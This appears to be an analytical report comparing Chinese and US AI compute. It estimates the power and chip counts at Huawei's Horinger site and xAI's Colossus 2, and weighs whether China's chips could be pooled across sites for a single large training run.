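China can supply enough electricity for very large clusters of inefficient chips, but it doesn't have enough chips to build them. At Huawei's data centre in Horinger, each H100e needs about two and a half times as much power as at Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even at that rate, servers for all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need only about 2 gigawatts, which is very little for the Chinese grid.

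### Electricity supply and prices

In its study of CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's 384-chip system, SemiAnalysis argues that a company with abundant power can sensibly accept less efficient chips and connect more of them, even with optical links that use still more power. CloudMatrix 384 uses a little over twice as much power per operation as Nvidia's NVL72. Since 2011, China has added well over 1,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, as much as the entire US grid has.

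In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, the financial commentator Heffernan argues that energy will settle the contest between the two countries. He writes that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. China's advantage is large, but the eight-to-one figure probably overstates it, because much of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, which run at full output only part of the time.

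Electricity is also cheap where China is building. The government steers data centres towards the less populated west, and China is on course to nearly double its data-centre capacity within five years, according to Taipei Times (2026). One computing centre in Horinger pays 0.32 yuan (4.4 cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to the state newspaper China Daily. Officials in Xinjiang, in the far west, offer investors a 20% discount on electricity, Tom's Hardware reports.

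Low electricity prices reduce total costs only slightly, because chips and buildings cost far more than electricity. Huawei's Horinger site cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). If cooling and other overheads add 40% to the servers' power, running the site at full power for a year would cost about $92 million at 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 1.4% of what the site cost. Colossus 2 uses less electricity per H100e, so it could pay about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour and still spend no more on electricity per H100e than Horinger.

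American developers worry more about getting enough power quickly, and some now generate their own instead of waiting for the grid. xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs Colossus 2 on gas turbines installed just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). In April 2026, civil-rights and environmental groups sued, alleging that xAI was running turbines without permits. State regulators counted 46 turbines, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, later counted 59 in satellite images. Opposing a request for an injunction, xAI said that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

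So far this approach has worked. Colossus 2 grew from 239 megawatts in October 2025 to 946 in June 2026, so xAI added about four times Horinger's present capacity in eight months. A shortage of grid power may make American sites more expensive and legally riskier, but it hasn't stopped companies from building them.

### How satellite images give an estimate for Horinger

Horinger is in Inner Mongolia, near the regional capital, Hohhot. Huawei doesn't publish how many chips it has there, so Epoch AI works mainly from satellite images. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment on and around a building limits how much computing it can support. Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling units to calculate how much heat they can remove. This gives an upper limit on IT power, the electricity used by the computing hardware.

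Four Horinger buildings have the dense cooling typical of AI hardware, enough for 286 megawatts in total, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a summary of the November 2026 study. Epoch AI then allows for empty space, using the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger district, about 76%:

286 megawatts × 0.76 ≈ 217 megawatts

That matches Epoch AI's figure of 216 megawatts for all four buildings, three of which were operating in August.

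Epoch AI dates each building by its stage of construction. Satellites record different colours a moment apart, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured smear in the image. Epoch AI treats these smears as a sign that a finished building is running, and also looks for water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. In March 2026, for example, Building 4 had its cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI didn't count it until May. The table gives the running total after each building opened.

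| Date | Building added | Total compute (H100e) | Total IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 41,000 | 87 |
| August 2026 | 5 | 81,000 | 170 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 2 | 104,000 | 216 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 6 | 141,000 | 351 |

To convert power into compute, Epoch AI uses Huawei's sales to infer which chips Huawei installed, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. For August, it estimates about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. At 0.76 H100e for each 910C, these add up to roughly 81,000 H100e.

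The capacities of Horinger's substation and backup generators also support the power estimate. According to Xataka, the substation can supply 304 megawatts and the generators 230. Epoch AI usually assumes that a site of this kind needs 1.4 times its IT power once cooling and losses are included. For the four buildings, that would be 302 megawatts, just under the substation's capacity.

The occupancy figure is less reliable because it is an average for a whole district. If Huawei had filled every rack in the three operating buildings, Horinger would have about 107,000 H100e. About 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

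These errors are small compared with the gap in compute between Horinger and the largest American sites. Colossus 2 has an estimated 1,112,000 H100e, so Horinger has about 7% as much compute. If the Horinger figure were 1.4 times too low and the Colossus 2 figure 1.4 times too high, Colossus 2 would still have seven times as much compute. The Colossus 2 estimate is more reliable because SpaceX disclosed chip counts and power in the documents for its stock-market listing. The documents describe clusters of 110,000 GB200 chips, 110,000 GB300s and at least 220,000 more GB300s.

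Horinger doesn't appear to be catching up with Colossus 2. xAI's next building should bring Colossus 2 to 1,824,000 H100e and 1,531 megawatts in early 2027. Horinger is projected to have 141,000 H100e a year later, about 8% as many. One report mentions a second phase that could expand Horinger to as many as 50 buildings, but Epoch AI calls it unconfirmed.

SemiAnalysis expects Colossus 2 to grow faster than Epoch AI projects. It estimates that the site had 0.4 gigawatts in January 2026 and could reach 2.4 by the end of the year, according to *Colossus Илона Маска растёт на глазах* (2026). SemiAnalysis bases this on how quickly xAI is installing power equipment, so its figure probably includes the electricity for cooling. Multiplying Epoch AI's projection by 1.4 to account for this gives 2.1 gigawatts, which removes most of the difference.

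### What one gigawatt buys

Dividing each site's IT power by its compute gives the power needed per H100e. The next table adds two sites. VNET Bayin Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, is larger than Horinger and probably uses 910Cs. New Carlisle, Anthropic's site in Indiana, mostly uses chips that Amazon designed. In November 2026 it had more IT power than any other site Epoch AI tracks, though Colossus 2 had more compute.

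| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | Kilowatts per H100e | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | Mostly Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 | 480,000 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C (estimated) | 221 | 123,000 | 1.8 | 560,000 |
| New Carlisle | Mostly Amazon's own | 1,037 | 700,000 | 1.5 | 680,000 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 | 1,180,000 |

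A gigawatt therefore supports about 2.5 times as much compute at Colossus 2 as at Horinger. This is reasonably close to SemiAnalysis's figures. According to Xataka, SemiAnalysis puts Nvidia's newest chips at about 2.5 times the efficiency of Huawei's. Its comparison of CloudMatrix 384 with the NVL72 gives a factor of a little over two. However, the Horinger result isn't independent evidence, because Epoch AI estimates the number of Ascend chips there using a figure for power per chip that it partly assumes.

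A large site can run on inefficient chips. Anthropic uses New Carlisle even though it needs about 1.7 times as much power per H100-equivalent of compute as Colossus 2.

The gap is wider for training, because H100e measures peak speed. If an Nvidia cluster reaches 36% of its peak in training and an Ascend cluster only 18% to 22.5%, the values used earlier, a gigawatt at Colossus 2 would support four to five times as much training as one at Horinger. The gap could double if the developer trained in 8 bits on Nvidia chips and 16 bits on the 910C.

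With enough chips, China could still make up for this by using more electricity. Matching Colossus 2's present peak speed with Horinger's mix of chips would take about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power, or 3.3 gigawatts with cooling and losses. That is a lot for one site, but Chinese companies already plan sites of about one gigawatt. Matching Colossus 2 would also take nearly 1.5 million 910Cs, which, measured in H100e, is about a quarter more than Huawei's entire expected output for 2026.

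The efficiency gap may also grow. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for compute every seven, which implies that the largest sites get about 40% more compute per watt each year. Huawei would have to improve at the same rate to keep the gap from growing.

### Why the newer chip looks less efficient

Epoch AI projects, surprisingly, that the new chips in Building 6 at Horinger will need more power for the same compute than the site's older chips. Huawei reportedly plans to install Ascend 950 chips in the building, which can hold 100,000 of them. Epoch AI assumes that these will be the 950DT version and that 76% of the space will be in use. The building would then add about 37,000 H100e and need 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 2.1 for the older chips.

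By other measures the chip is more efficient, as one would expect of a newer chip with smaller dies. The table divides the projected power by different measures of chip performance. For the 910C, it uses the average power per chip in the three operating buildings.

| Measure | 910C | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Kilowatts per chip, including its share of the system | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Kilowatts per H100e | 2.1 | 3.6 |
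| Watts per trillion FLOP/s at the lowest precision suitable for training | 2.0 (16-bit) | 1.8 (8-bit) |
| Watts per trillion operations a second at the chip's lowest precision | 1.0 (8-bit) | 0.9 (4-bit) |
| Kilowatts per TB/s of memory bandwidth | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Most of the conflict arises because the H100e measure uses the 910C's 8-bit speed, which is of little use for training. The 950DT has 8-bit floating point, so a developer who can train in that format gets slightly more computing per watt than from a 910C at 16 bits. Running models at 4 bits gives a similar small gain.

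Even by these figures, the 950DT is only about 10% more efficient, so the projected power may be too high. Nobody has measured a working building full of these chips, and Huawei could have planned extra capacity for a later generation. If the 950DT needed 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, Building 6 would use about 78 megawatts instead of 135. Horinger's projected compute would not change, because Epoch AI calculates it from the number of chips.

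### DeepSeek's plans and other large Chinese sites

DeepSeek is planning a much larger site at Ulanqab, about 350 kilometres from Beijing. Bloomberg reported a data centre of roughly one gigawatt that could start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* says that DeepSeek hasn't announced the project and that its cost and construction schedule are unclear.

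Bloomberg's sources said in September that DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). DeepSeek wants the chips to run its models and does not currently plan to train on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT for more demanding work (Outlook Business, *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*). Unless that plan changes, the cluster will help narrow the compute ratio only indirectly, by freeing other chips for training.

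The order would also leave most of the site's power unused. At Epoch AI's projected 1.8 kilowatts per chip, 160,000 chips would need 285 megawatts. Using the full gigawatt would take about 400,000 chips if the gigawatt includes cooling, and about 560,000 if it doesn't. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 950DT chips in 2026. At about half an H100e each, the 160,000 chips equal roughly 81,000 H100e, the same as Horinger in August 2026.

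VNET Bayin Ulanqab, in the same area, already has more compute than Horinger. VNET, a Chinese data-centre company, says the campus was built for large language models, including training them. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the site has 123,000 H100e and projects that it will reach 388,000 H100e and 700 megawatts by late 2027. It has about 11% of Colossus 2's compute, so the 7% figure for Horinger slightly understates how large Chinese sites have become.

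Epoch AI thinks ByteDance may own and use the hardware at Bayin Ulanqab, but calls this speculative, and it estimates the chip type instead of observing it. The projected growth would require about 350,000 more 910Cs, roughly four-fifths of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 before its stock of foreign memory runs out. VNET could finish the buildings on time and still have to wait for newer chips.

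Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it, according to one unnamed person cited in a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. The same person said Z.ai will train its GLM models there and has built or operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Filling a gigawatt at Horinger's efficiency would take about 480,000 H100e, more than half of Huawei's 2026 output, so the site's power capacity is weak evidence of how much computing it does now.

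Huawei is building another large campus at Wuhu, in eastern China, which Epoch AI expects to reach about 151,000 H100e in December 2027, according to Xataka. The campus is part of a wider project on a 760-acre island in the Yangtze basin, where China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are also building, according to TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country*. Planners chose the location to serve users in Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing quickly, which suggests that much of the capacity is for inference. OODA Loop reports that the project involves 15 companies and $37 billion of investment, about what Epoch AI thinks Colossus 2 alone has cost.

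Some planned sites depend on Nvidia chips instead. According to Tom's Hardware, companies proposed 39 data centres in western China that would use about 115,000 Hopper chips, 80,500 of them at one site. US export controls covered those chips, and it was unclear how the companies would get them. Xinjiang had a completed centre with computing power equivalent to about 12,000 H100s.

### Whether power or chips are the limit

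Chinese companies are reportedly short of chips rather than the electricity to run them. Filling DeepSeek's order could take more than a year because shortages of advanced memory and other parts limit Huawei's output, according to Outlook Business. Heffernan estimates that the chips Huawei has made since 2025 can use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. His figures support the view that chips are the constraint more than the view that energy will decide the contest.

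Beijing has made the shortage worse by telling new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Money is also a limit. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American cloud companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. But even with unlimited money, Chinese companies could buy only as many Ascend chips as Huawei makes.

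The 500,000-chip cluster that Huawei has announced for the Ascend 950 would need about 0.9 gigawatts of IT power, based on Epoch AI's projections. China could probably supply that at one site, since Z.ai and DeepSeek are planning for about as much. But the cluster would have less than a quarter of Colossus 2's current compute.

Chips will probably remain the limit until at least 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make roughly 1 million H100 equivalents that year with Chinese memory alone. These would need only 2 to 4 gigawatts, depending on whether they were as power-efficient as the 910C or as the 950DT is projected to be.

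Electricity could start to matter around 2030 if production grows very quickly. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e that year. At 2.1 kilowatts each, they would need 25 to 38 gigawatts, or 35 to 53 with cooling and losses. Newer chips should need less power for the same compute, but China would still have to build substations and transmission lines for data centres on a scale it hasn't needed so far.

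A power shortage in the United States could affect the ratio sooner. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 49 gigawatts would run about 41 million H100e, nearly twice Nvidia's expected output for 2026. If those chips stood idle, the American lead in total compute would grow much more slowly. The effect on the largest single run would probably be smaller, because a developer short of power could cut back other work first. SemiAnalysis also considers Elon Musk's goal of adding 10 gigawatts in 2027 achievable if SpaceX keeps to its schedule, which suggests that a shortage would not be severe enough to stop the leading companies from building.

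## Whether China's chips could be gathered for one run

No Chinese company or agency appears to have combined chips from several owners for one large training run. Engineers could probably connect distant sites if the sites had similar chips and very fast links. A bigger obstacle is that competing companies own the chips and already use them. Government programmes have so far done more to spread chips around the country than to concentrate them.

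### Who has the chips

There is no known breakdown of China's AI compute by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) treats all Chinese companies as one group and estimates that they owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Google alone owned about 25%, equivalent to 5 million H100s. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, according to Epoch AI. A large American tech company can therefore assemble a huge cluster from its own chips.

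ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu run their own data centres, and Huawei has cloud sites such as Horinger. ByteDance had the largest share of the Chinese market for paid access to AI models in the first half of 2025, at 37.5%, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). But that market was worth only $184 million, and most of ByteDance's AI use is in its own products, so its market share is a poor guide to how many chips it has.

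*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the three state-owned telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are probably the leading investors in the government's data-centre programme. Local governments have built many smaller centres. Start-ups mostly rent computing capacity, and *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) notes that they can rent it from Alibaba and ByteDance, which also compete with them in developing models. Moonshot was hiring people to buy cloud capacity, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax were all recruiting for their own data centres.

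Official descriptions can make Chinese compute sound more concentrated than it is. The government calls Horinger a "data-centre cluster", but the computers there don't form a single training cluster. Horinger is a whole district, where Hanso lists investments by Huawei, three state-owned banks and all three telecom operators.

China's compute, however, is no more scattered across sites than America's. VNET's campus at Ulanqab, the largest Chinese site described earlier, has about 4% of the compute that China probably had by the end of 2026. Colossus 2 has about 3.5% of the American total, if the United States still had 72% of the world's compute. The largest Chinese site is small mainly because China has so few chips.

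### What the chips are already doing

Serving users takes a large and growing number of chips. China was processing 140 trillion tokens a day by early 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024, according to National Data Administration figures cited by Fortune China (2026). If the average model used 10 billion parameters per token, at 2 FLOP per parameter, this would take 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. Every eight days, that would equal the estimated compute used to train Kimi K3.

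At 10% of peak 8-bit speed, that much work would occupy about 160,000 H100e, or about 820,000 with 50 billion active parameters. Reusing stored results for repeated prompts reduces the load, but companies also need spare chips for the busiest hours.

Even so, some chips sit idle. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, says that most customers other than developers of foundation models rarely use more than 20% of their GPU capacity for any one business application. Wang and Yang (2026), in *从一度电到“一度算力”寻找智能时代的计量标尺*, quote him comparing this to renting a car for a month and driving it for two or three days. Fang's company charges customers only for the computing they use, so he has a reason to stress the waste. This idle time is little use for a frontier run, which needs the same chips continuously for months.

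AI developers also need chips for experiments. Final training runs accounted for less than half of research compute spending at the three companies Epoch AI studied.

| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

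For Z.ai and MiniMax, Epoch AI took the total spending from the documents for their stock-market listings. It then estimated the training compute of the models each company released, allowing a delay of one quarter between spending and release, and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI assumed Nvidia H800s in most cases, with utilisation of 15–35% in pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $2.2 million. It repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to get a range.

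The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. That is a lower bound, because the company's total still includes research for those models. For all three companies, final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips spend more time idle during experiments.

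A company that is behind should be able to copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Epoch AI considers three companies too few to settle the question.

Even a small share of a company's annual compute can be a large share of what it has during the run. If Z.ai had spent its entire 12.3% on one 90-day run, that run would have used half of the company's research compute while it lasted. A developer also needs to test its software on the full cluster beforehand, because some problems appear only at that size. Meituan's scheduling program, for example, crashed at 10,000 chips. A national project would therefore have to borrow chips for much longer than the final run.

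### Combining different chips

The compute inside China comes from many kinds of chips. The table shows, by chip type, ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| Chips | Number | H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 27% |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips, several types | Uncertain | 452,000 | 25% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 12% |
| Nine other Chinese makers | 1,195,000 | 204,000 | 11% |
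| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 11% |
| Older Nvidia chips and AMD chips | 354,000 | 123,000 | 7% |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 6% |

Adding slower chips to a training run may not make it any faster. Suppose a developer has 10,000 Ascend 910Cs and adds 10,000 910Bs, which are half as fast. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the 910Cs finish first and wait for the 910Bs, so the run is no faster than it was with the 910Cs alone. If each 910C instead gets twice as much work as each 910B, the run is 50% faster than with the 910Cs alone.

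Chips from different companies are harder to combine. Each maker has its own software for calculations and for sending data between chips, and the chips differ in memory, networks and the number formats they support. Small differences in how two chips round numbers can also make errors harder to trace.

Pipeline parallelism avoids some of these problems by putting different layers on different chips. Each maker's chips can work on their own layers and exchange only the results at the boundary. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2025), a white paper from a Nanjing networking laboratory, describes software that divides the layers this way. The software rates each type of chip by its arithmetic, memory and links, measures what each layer needs, and looks for the division that takes the least time.

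These projects are still far smaller than a frontier run. The white paper's sample inventory for the scheduler lists 128 Nvidia A100s and 80 Ascend 910Bs. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has worked with China Telecom and China Unicom to train a model on mixed chips 1,500 kilometres apart, but Zhou and colleagues complain that groups doing such work publish few details.

Chinese developers are preparing to use more kinds of chips. One ByteDance job advertisement gives priority to applicants who know Ascend and Cambricon chips, and Z.ai says it trained GLM-Image, a 16-billion-parameter image model, entirely on domestic hardware. But Wu and colleagues think Chinese developers rarely use domestic chips to pre-train large models.

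New purchases are making the mix of chips more varied. Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that domestic chips made up 41% of Chinese AI chip sales in 2025 and only about half of those came from Huawei. Any large pooled run would probably use a single type of chip, most likely the 910C, and so would leave out nearly three-quarters of the compute in China.

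### Training across distant sites

Whether two sites can train one model together depends on which data has to travel between them. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to cross 2,000 kilometres of fibre. This rules out tensor parallelism between sites that far apart, because it requires chips to exchange partial results several times in every layer. In a model with 60 layers and four exchanges per layer, the chips would spend at least 2.4 seconds waiting during the processing of each small piece of a batch. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep tensor and expert parallelism inside a single data centre.

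Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, so the amount of data matters much more than the delay. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example has 2 terabytes of gradients at 16 bits. If two sites with a total of 10,000 H100s each held full copies of the model, they would have to swap these gradients within each 2.4-second step, which would require a link carrying 6.7 terabits a second each way. With 100,000 H100s, the step would take a tenth as long, so the link would have to carry 67 terabits a second each way.

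Pipeline parallelism needs less bandwidth between the sites. One site could hold the first half of the layers and the other the second half, so only the results at the halfway point would have to travel. If the model represents each token with 10,000 numbers at that point, a step of 16 million tokens sends 320 gigabytes forward and the same amount back. With 10,000 chips, that takes about 1.1 terabits a second each way, a sixth of the bandwidth needed to send the gradients. Good software can send the results for one piece of the batch while the chips work on the next.

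Developers can reduce the traffic further by compressing the data or exchanging it less often. If each site trained alone for 100 steps before the two averaged their models, average traffic would drop from 6.7 terabits to 67 gigabits a second. But the two models diverge between exchanges, so the final model may learn less from the same amount of text.

Google says it trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra across several of its data centres, so a frontier run can be split between sites. The largest known Chinese test with published figures is much smaller. China Telecom trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs connected by 120 kilometres of fibre, and reached over 95% of the efficiency of a single site, according to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*. By comparison, Meituan used about 50 times as many chips for LongCat-2.0.

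Long links can also be expensive. Renting a private line of 1 gigabit a second from eastern to western China costs about 160,000 yuan ($22,000) a month, according to Hanso. At that price, the link in the pipeline example would cost about $24 million a month, more than renting the 10,000 chips. Telecom operators with their own fibre would pay far less, which is one reason they lead much of the work.

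### The national computing network

In December 2025 the Chinese government put the Future Network Test Facility (CENI) into operation. It connects 40 cities with 55,000 kilometres of optical links. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* relays the claim that computing centres on the network reach 98% of the efficiency of a single centre. Tom's Hardware's *China switches on CENI research network with 72TB transfer test across 1000km* more cautiously calls CENI an experimental research network.

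Liu Yunjie, who directs the project, gave the 98% figure for computing centres 2,000 kilometres apart, according to *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (Jin, 2025), a Science and Technology Daily report on the launch. The report doesn't give the number or type of chips. Liu also said that a model with roughly 100 billion parameters needs more than 500,000 training steps, and that each step takes about 16 seconds on the network. At that rate, the run would last about three months. If each step processed 16 million tokens, only about 1,500 H100s at 40% utilisation could do the run in the same time.

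The demonstration that Jin watched was a file transfer, in which engineers sent data from the FAST radio telescope over a reserved channel at 50 gigabits a second. When they added competing traffic, the reserved channel kept its speed, while an ordinary one fell from 42 gigabits a second to less than 1. Reliable speed is useful for training because a single late delivery can hold up every chip. But at 50 gigabits a second, the data for one step of the pipeline example would take 51 seconds to arrive, while the calculation would take only 2.4 seconds.

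The transfer times are also odd. Jin reports that 72 terabytes arrived in about 1.6 hours instead of the 699 days they would have taken over the ordinary internet. At 50 gigabits a second, the transfer should take 3.2 hours. A transfer taking 699 days would mean a connection of about 10 megabits a second, slower than many home connections.

Zhou and colleagues, who work on the same networking programme, make more modest claims than the headlines. They want to help ordinary companies adapt existing models, which might take a few dozen chips for three days. They think a developer training a frontier model would want all its chips in one building or, if that were impossible, at two or three nearby sites with the same hardware. They think it wouldn't consider sites with different owners.

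Most of the national network is meant to match customers with available computers. *算力互联互通行动计划*, a government plan for connecting computing resources, aims for standard connections between the country's public computing centres by 2028. It covers centres with different owners, chip types and regions, and describes the effort as market-led. Such a system could make better use of idle chips by sending many small jobs to different places. It wouldn't let those chips train one model, because they would have to exchange data at every step, which separate jobs don't require.

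Even this simpler goal has been difficult. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association that found that only 34–41% of racks in three western clusters were in use and that many centres were storing data instead of computing. The association blamed high line costs, incompatible software and the lack of national technical guidance. Some centres received jobs written for GPUs but had only ordinary processors.

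### What the state could do

The Chinese government can influence where chips go in several ways, but it is not known to have used any of them to gather chips for one model. Its main programme for building data centres, "East Data, West Computing", began in February 2022 with eight regional hubs and ten data-centre clusters. By June 2024 it had attracted 43.5 billion yuan ($6 billion) of direct investment. Hanso credits the programme with supporting DeepSeek's training, but his example is a DeepSeek model running for users in Wuhu.

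Local subsidies tend to spread chips out. Wu and colleagues suggest that provinces compete to support their own AI champions. Zhou and colleagues say local construction projects have scattered China's chips among cities. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by the government research institute CAICT, found that use varies widely between AI computing centres, particularly those built by local governments or state-owned investors. Small centres can fine-tune and run models, but CAICT says pre-training a large model takes a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips.

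Officials in Zhongwei, one of the western data-centre clusters, now pay builders only once they have found customers and installed equipment. This should reduce the number of empty buildings, but it doesn't favour one large cluster of chips over many small ones.

Beijing can allocate chips more directly through its control over imports. In 2026 it decided which companies could receive H200s, and several large internet companies got about 10,000 each. It could have let a single company import far more if it had wanted one very large cluster. Its order that state-funded data centres buy domestic chips raises demand for Ascend, but this also applies to many separate buyers.

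China's government has shown that it can coordinate companies when it considers the goal important enough. Chan compares its semiconductor effort to the Manhattan Project and says Huawei has taken the lead in coordinating chip factories and equipment makers. In AI, he thinks policymakers care more about spreading the technology through the economy than about building artificial general intelligence. If that is right, Beijing has little reason to take chips away from existing services to train one very large model.

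Pooling chips has some support in China. *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends large-scale cooperation between computing centres to overcome the shortage at any one site. Such a project could attempt a model that no single Chinese company has the chips to train. If the developer released the model openly, as many Chinese companies do, the companies that lent chips could use it in return.

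The rent would be affordable. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, renting 500,000 H100e for 90 days would cost $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion. Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan. Losing the use of the chips for other work would be a bigger problem than the rent. Companies would have to limit their services or postpone their own research while a competitor prepared and trained the model, possibly for much longer than 90 days. They would also have to agree on who controlled the data and the finished model.

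Pooling would also mean committing the chips to one developer. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have each led Chinese AI at different times, and competition has given them strong reasons to use their chips well. A central planner could easily choose the wrong developer or a poor design. The extra compute might then fail to produce a better model, just as xAI's Grok 4 scored below GPT-5 despite using far more compute.

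Building a large cluster from new chips would be easier than collecting old ones from their owners. In July 2026, the Chinese computer maker Sugon exhibited what China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls the first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 AI cards. Sugon is a major shareholder in the chip designer Hygon, and if the cluster uses chips like those Hygon has sold so far, its 100,000 cards provide only about 17,000 H100e of compute.

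A similar cluster of Huawei's newer chips would have about three times as much compute. The government could press Huawei to send most of several months' production to one developer. That developer would have identical chips, probably on one site, and could keep them for experiments. Other customers would have to wait even longer, but nobody would have to give up a working cluster.

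## How far concentration could change the ratio by 2030

A Chinese developer that used every chip at Huawei's Horinger site for three months could do a training run five to eight times as large as Kimi K3's. The compute ratio would still be about 20 if an American developer used every chip at Colossus 2 for the same length of time. If the Chinese state pooled chips from across the country, the ratio could fall to around 5 in 2028, provided that American companies didn't pool theirs.

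### Filling the largest sites

Epoch AI estimates that in August 2026 the chips at Horinger could perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 8 bits. The 910C can't train in 8-bit floating point, so a training run would use 16 bits, at half that speed. With 30% utilisation for 90 days, the whole site would perform:

8.0 × 10¹⁹ × 0.30 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This total does not account for time lost to failures. With 60% uptime it drops to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still about ten times the compute of any known run on Chinese chips and five times the estimate for Kimi K3.

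The number of chips at Horinger is also uncertain. On 6 November, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the site from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e and its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu campus from 97,000 to 53,000, according to its *AI data centers updates* (2026). Its estimate of Wuhu's power barely changed, but it now thinks the campus has far fewer 910Cs and many Nvidia H20s.

Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second at 8 bits. A 90-day run at 16 bits, with 40% utilisation and 90% uptime, would perform 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about six times as much as Grok 4. That is 16 times as much as the Horinger run without interruptions and 28 times as much as the Horinger run with 60% uptime. The next table breaks the ratio into its factors, using 20% as a middle value for Horinger's delivered efficiency. The American total is 72% of the world's 44 million H100e.

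| Factor | Colossus 2 | Horinger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's total compute, end of 2026 (H100e) | 32 million | 3.2 million | 10 |
| Concentration share | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| Delivered efficiency | 36% | 20% | 1.8 |
| Duration (days) | 90 | 90 | 1.0 |
| Whole run (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 25 |

Most of the gap comes from the total number of chips. If Horinger had the same share of China's compute as Colossus 2 has of America's, the ratio would still be 18.

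Concentration would help China much more if American developers didn't respond. A full Horinger run would give a ratio of only 3 to 5 when compared with Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate. American developers might well keep splitting their largest sites between users or runs. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI (the merged SpaceX and xAI) all use Colossus 2, and Epoch AI warns that a single run may not use a whole data centre. But OpenAI could attempt a run nearly as large as one using all of Colossus 2, since its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, reached an estimated 1,019,000 H100e on 1 November.

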